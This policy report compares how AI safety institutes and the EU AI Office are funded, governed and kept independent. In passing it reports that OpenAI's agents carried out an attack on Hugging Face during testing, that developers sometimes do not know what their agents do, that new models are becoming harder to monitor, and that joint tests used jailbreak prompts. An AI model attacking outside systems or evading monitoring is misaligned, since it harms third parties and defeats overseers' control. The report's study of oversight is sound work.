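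The lab is in a better position than these points suggest if it makes its suppliers compete with each other. It has credits from two rivals, and Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will also offer models and expertise. The lab could keep some weaker open-weight models running on its own computers, so that it would still have models to use if a supplier withdrew access.

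The lab will mostly look for diseases and treatments, where its sponsors have little reason to want a particular result, but its remit also includes biological risks that AI creates. If its scientists found that an OpenAI model helped people make a pathogen, they would have to report on the company that supplied much of their computing.

### Does company money bend research?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion (19% to 51%). Differences in study quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain these results,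 so a careful reviewer could easily have passed a biased study.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. She found that a drug looked more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, companies testing better drugs can't explain the difference. She attributed much of the effect to unpublished trials, which is a strong argument for a duty to publish.

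Evidence on AI research is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of academics at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI academics whose funding they could identify had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the money is, but not whether it changed anyone's findings.

The medical figures probably overstate the risk to most Alignment Project grants. Drug companies pay for trials of products they want to sell, whereas a proof in game theory will not make OpenAI's latest model look safe or unsafe. The risk is closer to the medical one when a grantee tests a contributor's model or safety method.

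For theoretical work, company money is more likely to affect the choice of subject. Both of the Alignment Project's questions rest on the assumption that developers will keep building more powerful systems, which suits the developers. A project on how to verify a halt to training would fit neither question well. The institute may have chosen the questions without prompting, since they match its own research on alignment and control, and it published them before OpenAI and Microsoft joined. But Anthropic was already a partner when it published them, and nobody outside the coalition knows what the partners discussed.

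Contributions could also affect how the institute behaves, because it tests the models of companies that pay for its largest grant scheme. The record so far is reassuring, since the institute published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra seven months after OpenAI announced its £5.6 million contribution.

### The safeguards in writing

Defenders of company contributions can reply that a pooled fund mixes donors' money together, outside reviewers judge proposals on merit, and researchers can publish whatever they find. These safeguards should all reduce the effect of sponsorship, but the British schemes promise them to very different degrees.

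| Safeguard | Systemic safety grants | Alignment Project | AI Biosecurity Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | No company partner announced | Several funders, but terms vary by funder | No; each company's credits work only with that company |
| Outside reviewers | Yes, for the first review | Final panel independent of the research sponsors | Scientific advisory committee promised |
| Right to publish | Duty to share findings, with exceptions by written agreement | Case by case | No terms announced |
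| Contributors kept out of selection | No company partner announced | No; each funder may apply its own criteria | No rule announced |

The institute's strongest publication rule applies to the scheme with no company partner, which needs it least. The Alignment Project's independent panel is a real protection, but its value depends on what a funder can do after the panel has finished. If a company can only decline to pay for a project that others then fund, little is lost. But if its refusal ends the project, the company can veto the ideas it considers riskiest, and the applicant may never learn why.

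The institute could strengthen its rules with little effort. It could publish each partner's contribution and list any project on which a funder overruled the panel. It could also require researchers to share their findings, as its 2024 scheme did, with a fixed delay for dangerous details. Some companies might give less on those terms. OpenAI at least would have trouble objecting, because it has said publicly that its money does not influence which projects are selected and that the field needs researchers whose ideas don't fit any one company's plans.

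## Institutes hosted by research organisations: Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan

A government that wants more than a grant scheme can build its testing body on an existing organisation, as Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan each did in some form in 2024. This gave them staff, offices and a payroll without waiting for a new law, and in principle many of their researchers have an employer other than a minister. But all four governments still fund the work, and each kept some say over it.

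### Canada's two research streams

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is about £5.4 million a year at C$1.85 to the pound, roughly a twelfth of UK AISI's funding. The institute was set up by government decision and has no statute of its own. A dedicated office in the federal innovation department runs its policy and international work, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. Other organisations do the research. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) divides that research into two streams, which differ mainly in who picks the subjects.

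The National Research Council, the government's research agency, carries out the "government-directed" projects. It had started 13 by late 2025, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of AI agents and ways to evaluate models. Officials can use these projects to answer questions a department needs answered, but they are unlikely to choose subjects they would rather avoid.

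CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto, received C$27 million to run the other stream. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) calls this programme independent, and the way it chooses topics mostly supports this. Researchers lead the projects, and a council of experts under co-directors Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis meets monthly to advise CIFAR. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the programme drew on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, for its first topics.

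CIFAR is not fully independent, though. It also runs Canada's national AI strategy, so it depends on the federal government for more than safety research. The strategy's executive director and a representative of the National Research Council sit on the council. Most other members come from the three national AI institutes, whose researchers are among the most likely applicants.

CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reported that ten projects got C$100,000 each for one year, which leaves C$1.4 million for two larger teams. One team is studying AI-generated material in the justice system, and the other is studying AI models' bias against dialects. Kyle had excluded bias from UK AISI's work that same year, but CIFAR could fund the subject without a minister choosing it.

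The institute's record on testing is more limited. When the institute launched, The Logic reported that its mandate included testing models, but that officials had not decided whether to seek access to them before release. The institute has since signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but the department's briefing lists no such agreement with an American developer. In July 2025 the institute and its Australian counterpart published work on AI-generated content for the international network of institutes, but this was a research agenda, not a test of any model.

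### Singapore's university centre

Singapore used an existing organisation as its AI safety institute. On 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's digital industry, gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the centre announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A government can make such a designation quickly and presumably withdraw it just as quickly.

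The centre dates from 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it S$50 million, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment*, and the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* says the grant started that October. The grant came before the safety institute and also pays for other work, such as analysing data without exposing private details. Neither source gives the institute's share, so its budget is hard to compare with those of other institutes.

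The Singapore AI Safety Institute's mandate covers testing, safe design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. Its *About Us* page says the institute is supposed to give "science-based input" to the government's work on AI rules and works in partnership with IMDA. The centre that houses it also has to grow Singapore's trust technology industry and help companies go digital. A finding that companies should hold back from using a popular model would help with the first task and hinder the second.

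Academic publishing habits suit some of this work. University researchers build their careers on public papers that carry their names. Like Britain's grantees, they expect to publish without an official's approval unless their funding contract requires it. Open papers are probably more useful than secret reports to a small country that wants to influence how others test AI.

Other government tasks fit a university less well. When a developer is about to release a new model, a government needs old tests repeated on it, but journal editors have little interest in such work. Universities also bring in students and visitors from around the world, which makes it awkward to house secret work on biological weapons. Singapore could give such work to a defence laboratory, but the public institute would then not cover some of the most serious risks.

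### South Korea and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute is one of the few AI testing bodies named in a national law. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported this plan before the institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

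Its director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters that day that the institute was "not a regulatory agency". Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* also reported a staff shortage and linked it to the institute's position as an ETRI affiliate. A unit inside a larger public body is usually bound by that body's limits on posts and pay.

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 says only that the science minister may operate a safety institute to protect people's lives and property from the risks of AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that the institute already existed, although CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) says that the law establishes it.

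The article gives the institute six main tasks:

- defining and analysing risks
- research on safety policy
- research on evaluation criteria and methods
- research on safety technology and standards
- cooperation with foreign bodies
- support for the safety duties that the Act places on developers

It allows the government to contribute to the institute's costs within budget limits but specifies no amount. It leaves the details of how the institute operates to a decree.

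The article listing the Korean institute's tasks protects it somewhat better than a British or American minister's announcement would. A Korean minister could not lawfully rewrite those tasks alone, the way Kyle and Lutnick did with their own bodies in 2025. The article also survived an amendment promulgated two days before the Act came into force (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). But it permits the minister to run and fund the institute without requiring it, so a hostile minister could let the institute decline without breaking the law. The article also doesn't fix the director's term or give the institute a right to publish.

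The Act also requires anyone who trains a system with at least 10²⁶ computing operations to assess and reduce its risks and report the results to the minister rather than the institute. Only the very largest models reach this threshold, which comes from the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The draft also promised at least a year without fines. The institute can help developers comply, but Article 12 gives it no power to demand a model.

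Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad among the institute's aims. Because the institute also represents the country in talks with foreign testers, it could easily come under pressure to speak well of Korean products.

Some of Korea AISI's regular work is far from model testing. *네 번째 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발표* (2026), the fourth in a series of forecasts, analyses three months of news coverage to measure which terms were most central to it. "Governance" came first on all three measures, which no term had done in the earlier reports. Experts then used the results to write scenarios. The forecast may help officials follow the debate, but a count of what journalists discuss gives little information about what a model can do. The institute has a separate section for evaluation.

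### Japan's secretariat and its many ministries

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its secretariat is at the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry that runs national computing exams and works on cyber security. IPA is more of a technical agency than a research laboratory. The institute's first executive director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurance company Sompo Japan and had earlier worked at IBM.

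IPA employs the secretariat, but a council of ministries and agencies, led by the Cabinet Office, sets the institute's direction. The council includes the ministries for the economy, communications, education, foreign affairs and defence, as well as the police and the Digital Agency. Public research organisations such as RIKEN also take part.

The institute has so many members that a single minister would find it hard to use it for their own purposes. But a report that embarrasses one ministry has to get past the others, which have reason to protect it because they will want the same protection later. This favours advice that everyone can accept, and the institute's early work seems to fit that pattern. In September 2024 it published a guide to what developers should check when they evaluate an AI system and another on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Both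 guides are practical enough for a company with no safety team to use, but neither reports how a named product performed.

Japan passed its own AI law in May 2025 but, unlike South Korea, did not give its safety institute a statutory basis, so the institute still depends on agreement among ministries. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案要綱*, an outline of the bill, gives the law's purpose as promoting the development and use of AI and provides for a strategy headquarters in the government.

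At the end of 2025, Japan's government adopted its first national AI plan and decided to expand the institute. It reportedly intended to quickly double the staff from about 30 and later reach about 200, with the British institute as its model. That will take more than money. An institute of 30 people can coordinate and write guidance, but one of 200 would need its own test laboratory and agreements with developers, and somebody would have to decide which results it could release. A council of ministries is poorly suited to making that decision in the week before a model's release.

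### The international network and its joint tests

The four institutes are small and need each other's help. In 2024, 유, 노 and colleagues at a Korean software policy institute wrote that the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan had already agreed to cooperate on test frameworks, standards and staff exchanges. In November 2024, a larger group launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

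The network ran three joint tests in its first nine months.

| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Open and closed models | Agents: data leaks, fraud and hacking |

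The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. Singapore's institute coordinated the work. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to jailbreak the model. Each member could contribute languages spoken by its own people. Canada worked on Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which have large communities of speakers there but are not official languages.

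The testers then gave the prompts to both models. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers also checked the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and better against some harms than others. The automatic judge also varied in reliability. This matters because testers increasingly rely on such judges to mark answers they have no time to read, and a team that trusted an automatic judge in a language none of its members could read might well miss a failure.

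The exercise was too small to rank languages precisely. If the prompts were evenly divided, each language had about 130 for each type of harm, so the margin of error for a failure rate would be up to nine percentage points. The lessons on method are more reliable. The participants found that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture, and that human reviewers needed clearer instructions because reviewers in different countries could interpret the same guideline differently.

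The members have said little publicly about how they approve joint results for release. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada records that they published test results at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and made decisions about the network's governance at a meeting in Vancouver that July, but it does not describe the procedure for clearing results. A full paper on the language tests appeared on a preprint site in January 2026, almost a year after the exercise, when the developers were already selling newer models.

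Clearance was easier for the first two exercises because they used open-weight models and needed no developer's cooperation. The third exercise also covered closed models, and its organisers said they were mainly interested in problems of method, not in the scores. This is a reasonable priority while tests of agents are immature. Reports on method are also the easiest kind for nine or ten governments to agree on, because they don't include warnings against particular products.

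In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name omitted both "safety" and "institutes". The network followed the two largest testing bodies, those of Britain and the United States, rather than the majority in dropping "safety". Britain and the United States had removed the word from their bodies' names earlier that year, while Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan had kept it.

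The network's aims also narrowed to measurement. The Canadian briefing, written before the change, expressed hope that the network would contribute to safety standards that "could form the backbone of AI safety policies" in many countries. That was hard to reconcile with the American centre's task of opposing foreign regulation. Countries can support work on measurement whether or not they want to regulate, because good tests are useful either way. The narrower aim probably helped to keep the United States in the network, though the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not include the country.

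The network gives its smaller members shared tests and colleagues who can check their work, which is some of the support that Gilardi and Maggetti's regulators got from their own networks. But these members mainly lacked models, which the network could not supply. Belonging to the same network as the United States also did not protect Britain from the White House's reported request in September 2026.

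### Whether a research host helps

Hosting an institute at a research organisation best protects researchers' choice of subject when officials give up that decision, and Canada's CIFAR stream is the only clear example among the four countries. In Japan, a council keeps ministries in control of the agenda. In South Korea, the law lists the institute's tasks and the science minister controls it, so ETRI mainly houses it. Singapore's university researchers have their own academic interests, but IMDA gave the centre its role and much of its money.

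Freedom to publish is harder to judge because nobody has really tested it. None of these governments is publicly known to have stopped a report by its institute, as the White House did with the American centre. That could be because having a host organisation makes interference awkward, but more likely the institutes have rarely had findings that a government would want to suppress. Work such as a paper on dialect bias or a guide to red teaming doesn't threaten an election, a product launch or a secret operation.

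Such findings are missing mostly because the institutes lack access. None of the four has a public record comparable to UK AISI's of testing the leading American models before release. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, which excluded all four as well as UK AISI.

It would be unfair to blame the host organisations for the institutes' trouble getting models. Developers have tended to give early access to testers whose government can help or hurt them, or who find faults the developers want to fix. The American centre gets models despite its small budget because the developers are American. The Canadian institute's memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer, fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. A Canadian team of the same size inside the prime minister's office would probably still have trouble getting a model from Anthropic.

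Being hosted by research organisations is not the main reason these institutes are small. The American centre also has few staff, although it is part of a government agency, while UK AISI is large because ministers gave it a large budget. Japan plans to multiply its institute's staff while keeping the same host. Still, a host's hiring rules can slow a team's growth, as the early staff shortage in South Korea suggests, and a ministry may feel less need to fund work it has handed to another organisation.

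A more serious drawback of hosting an institute in a research organisation is its distance from government decisions. If a CIFAR grantee found that a model helped people to forge evidence, she could publish the result, but no official would have to read it. The Canadian government could require an existing office in its innovation department to respond publicly to serious findings within, say, 60 days. This would connect the researchers to ministers without letting ministers edit their papers.

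Testing open-weight models is the best opportunity for all four institutes. The leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, so tests of them show fairly early what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of this work suits a university or public laboratory because other teams can repeat it on the same model. The institutes could start on their present budgets, and neither a developer nor the White House could deny them access to the models.

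## The EU AI Office: model evaluation inside a regulator

The EU AI Office can demand access to closed models, whereas UK AISI, the US centre and the institutes in Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Japan have to ask developers for it. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 2 August 2026 it began to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against companies that develop general-purpose models. It evaluates models to find out whether their developers have obeyed the law, while research institutes mainly evaluate models to learn what they can do.

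### Part of the Commission

The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed the Office in the European Commission's department for digital policy and made it responsible for both enforcing the coming AI rules and fostering innovation. The AI Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate body. It gives the powers over general-purpose models to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the Office. A future Commission could therefore reorganise the Office about as easily as British ministers moved UK AISI, but removing its powers would be much harder because the European Parliament and the member states would have to change the law.

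By mid-2026 the Office had more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of a Politico story, counted 37 officials in the unit at the end of July. Around the same time, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Adding all of them to the safety unit would have roughly doubled its size, but the New York Times still put it at about 40 in late September. The new staff may work in other units, or AP may have mistaken the existing team for a new one.

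The Office's team of forty is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and it also has to read company reports and prepare legal cases. The team had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal.

The clearest public figure for the Office's spending on evaluation is a €9.08 million tender for outside help. That is about £7.8 million, roughly an eighth of what UK AISI receives in a year.

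### From a suspicion to a fine

The AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the Office.

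The Office's scientific panel, a group of outside experts set up under Article 68, can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects, for example, that a chatbot on sale in Europe helps people make a nerve agent. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to.

The AI Office would probably start with a request for information under Article 91, which lets the Commission require the developer to hand over its safety documents and anything else needed to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs the information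 for its own work.

If the documents are not enough to settle the question, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can demand access through the interface business customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The article has no explicit rule on whether a developer must supply a version with its safety filters switched off, which UK AISI often gets by agreement. The article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" could well cover this, but a company might dispute it.

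If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Under Article 101, it can fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

These powers are limited because the Act covers only models that a developer puts on the EU market, and it generally exempts testing before release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that this left the legal position unclear for the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The two positions are easier to reconcile for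 a model already on the market than for one that has never been released.

These powers, like the testing duty proposed in Britain, would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. A legal right of access to a model therefore does not guarantee testing before deployment, although developers may still agree to earlier tests to avoid trouble later.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them during the first year. Developers of models on sale before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules on labelling deepfakes also took effect on 2 August 2026, while the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and later.

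The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late if Borak's report is right.

Mondaq also divides the requests into two groups. One group went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. If this is correct, the figure of 30 reflects copyright enforcement more than safety. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that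 some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by October it was publicly known that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents their models had caused and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which means that a duty to report can miss incidents.

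According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI, which unlike the Commission has no legal powers, had already measured this in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had published the result in September, two months before the Commission asked.

By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine on a model developer under the Act. Several campaign groups, MEPs and researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the full range of powers, from evaluating models to removing them from the market. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the Commission president's party, had also complained that enforcement was too weak. Less than four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case, but the signatories were right that the Act's most demanding duties still depend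 largely on what developers declare about themselves. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

### Ministers, experts and contractors

The European Commission is a political body with its own aims, although the EU has no technology minister who can give the Office orders. The Commission presents the Office as a promoter of AI as well as a supervisor, with plans to help European companies develop and adopt AI. In July 2026, weeks before enforcement began, the Office published a report on how the EU could become more competitive in frontier AI.

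These aims could bias enforcement in either direction. A damaging finding about Mistral, a French developer, would hurt a company that Europe's industrial policy is meant to help. A finding against OpenAI could anger Washington, and the New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical consequences. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, including those of France and the US, but this does not resolve conflicts among the Commission's own goals. Still, American displeasure does not always deter the Commission, which fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July.

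The scientific panel is meant to provide outside judgement. The Commission has chosen 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Article 68 requires them to be independent of any AI developer, forbids them to take instructions, and requires each to declare their interests publicly. The Office must also have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest.

On paper, these rules are stricter than any known rules for UK AISI's advisory board. But the Commission selects the experts and decides whether to renew their terms, so it could remove a panel member who keeps sending unwelcome alerts by not renewing her term. The head of Portugal's competition authority lost the post in a similar way. The declarations at least let outsiders see whether a professor's laboratory takes money from a developer.

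The panel's rules cover ties to companies in more detail than ties to campaigners. The panel's vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society, one of the groups behind the November letter. This breaks no rule, and a campaign group does not profit from a model's sales, but a company facing an alert might well raise the connection.

Contractors could have more influence than the panel over what the Office measures. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the Commission divided the €9.08 million tender into six lots. Five cover particular risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation, and the sixth covers software for testing agents. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

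The first lot, worth up to about €1.8 million, deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won it, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The group must work out how someone might use AI in an attack with these weapons, build tests for those scenarios and assess frontier models. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also calls for contractors to hold workshops with the Office, set thresholds for concern and develop new tests that the Commission keeps private.

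Private tests are hard for other scientists to check, but the Office could let a few members of the scientific panel inspect them.

The pool of suitable contractors is small. SecureBio (2026), a member of the winning group, had earlier won a contract to build biological tests for the US centre. It has also tested models for OpenAI, which the Office supervises. A firm with this experience probably builds better tests than a newcomer, but it also has a reason not to upset its customers. Article 92 requires outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission to meet the panel's standard of independence. A contractor who only designs the test comes under the EU's ordinary procurement rules on conflicts of interest, even though the design can determine an evaluation's result.

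### What the Office can publish

Article 78 requires the Commission to keep the information it obtains confidential where this protects interests such as trade secrets, source code, the effectiveness of investigations, and public and national security. The same duty covers anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including panel members and contractors.

The article does not ban the Office from publishing evaluations. The Office could report that a model failed a test without revealing how the model works. But the Act does not require it to publish such a finding, and an official who reveals too much could face a complaint from the developer, so the safest choice is usually not to publish. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a list of names does not show customers how the models performed.

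Journalists can request documents under the EU's law on access to information. But the Commission can refuse if release would undermine an investigation or a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A test that forms part of a case could therefore stay secret for years.

Article 78 may also make it harder to work with foreign testers. It lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but UK AISI says it is not a regulator. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI Office and UK AISI have overlapping mandates and proposed four levels of engagement, from full collaboration to deliberate separation. The two could share test methods fairly easily, since methods need not contain a developer's secrets, but results from an unreleased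 model would be much harder to share.

So far the Office has mainly published guidance for companies, a code of practice and policy reports such as the one on competitiveness. None of its well-known publications resembles UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview or Astra. Virkkunen told journalists what the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how the companies had answered.

### Should the tester be able to fine the developer?

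The best argument for keeping research apart from enforcement is that developers may be less open with researchers who can penalise them. A developer that finds a worrying fault in an unfinished model has good reason to show it to researchers who can help fix it, but if they can also start a case that ends in a fine of 3% of turnover, it has good reason to call its lawyers first. Companies do seem to behave this way. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that AI companies have favoured testing with the British institute because it has no regulatory power.

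Events in spring 2026 offer some support for the idea that developers are less willing to give access to a body that may later fine them. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview by mid-April. By May the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about the model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models. But OpenAI volunteered access to one of its own models that May, so the prospect of fines did not deter every developer. UK AISI also had more testers and a longer relationship with Anthropic, either of which could explain why it got access and the Commission did not.

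Enforcement also raises the standard of evidence a test must meet. UK AISI could report that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and leave readers to allow for the small sample. A company facing a large fine would challenge the number of attempts, the choice of task and the version of the model before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission must also give the company a hearing before it imposes a fine. Lawyers will therefore want more runs and fewer public statements while a case is open. This makes the eventual finding more reliable, but too late for a hospital that needs a warning within days.

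The counterargument is that voluntary trust lasts only as long as it suits the company or its government. UK AISI had good relations with Anthropic but did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Developers may also behave better before anyone runs a test if they are a little afraid of the Office, which can ask for their internal results and punish false answers.

Air accident investigation offers a way to keep much of both benefits. EU law requires investigators to be independent of the authorities that certify aircraft, and it forbids them to assign blame, so that people will talk to them openly. They also have a legal right to the wreckage and the flight recorders, so they don't have to rely on goodwill for evidence. An AI research body could have a right of access to a model without any power to fine its developer. It would be hard to decide when the body's findings must go to the regulator. Companies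 will be as guarded with the researchers as with the Office if every finding is passed on, but if none are, the researchers might know about a serious danger that the regulator can't act on.

The European Commission has proposed a step that would partly separate model evaluation from regulation. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, promises to support an "EU evaluation capacity" in 2027. This would be a third-party tester, outside both the developer and the AI Office, that evaluates models' abilities and safeguards, including in cyber security. The Commission's stated reason is practical, as most of the leading organisations that do such tests before release are outside the EU.

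The new tester would have no power to certify or punish anyone. Its findings would still reach the Office, which enforces the rules, because developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must pass on reports from outside evaluators. The plan's description of the tester does not specify who would own it, whether developers would pay for its work or whether it could publish without their consent. These details matter more than its formal separation from the Office. A tester that depends on fees from developers would be less independent of them than the Office's own staff.

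*From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, a paper from March 2026, argues for a stronger EU agency dedicated to AI. An agency with its own statute could give its director a fixed term and partly separate testing from the Commission's industrial policy, but if it also took over enforcement, developers would be just as wary of it. On 16 November, in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called for more capacity to evaluate AI independently of companies and non-European actors, but their abstract includes no call for independence from the Commission.

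Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that the German government decided on 8 June to set up a national institute but left its scope unsettled. They argue for a GmbH, a German private limited company, partly because it would allow more flexible pay. The institute could do the informal research that the Office finds difficult, and the Commission could appoint its staff as independent experts under Article 92 when a developer refuses to cooperate. The institute would then have to persuade developers that what they showed it voluntarily would not be used as evidence against them.

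## The Alan Turing Institute and ARIA: two British bodies outside the ministry

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a private company, which is roughly the form Pralle and colleagues recommend for Germany. Ministers do not appoint its head, but it still changed course after the technology secretary wrote to its chair in 2025 and linked his demands to its funding. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has firmer protection because an act of Parliament limits what ministers can order it to do. But Parliament also left ARIA outside freedom of information law.

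Both bodies work on AI security, but neither has UK AISI's job of testing frontier models before release. The Turing develops defences against cyberattacks and belongs to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, industry and universities. ARIA funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on proving mathematically that an AI system will behave safely.

### A charity that lives on public money

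The Alan Turing Institute dates from March 2015. Its members are the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is a public funder, the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, and University College London. Its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) gives its legal purpose as furthering education for the public benefit, particularly through research in the data sciences. Charity law requires the trustees to decide for themselves how best to serve that purpose. They may accept government money with conditions, but they may not simply carry out a minister's wishes.

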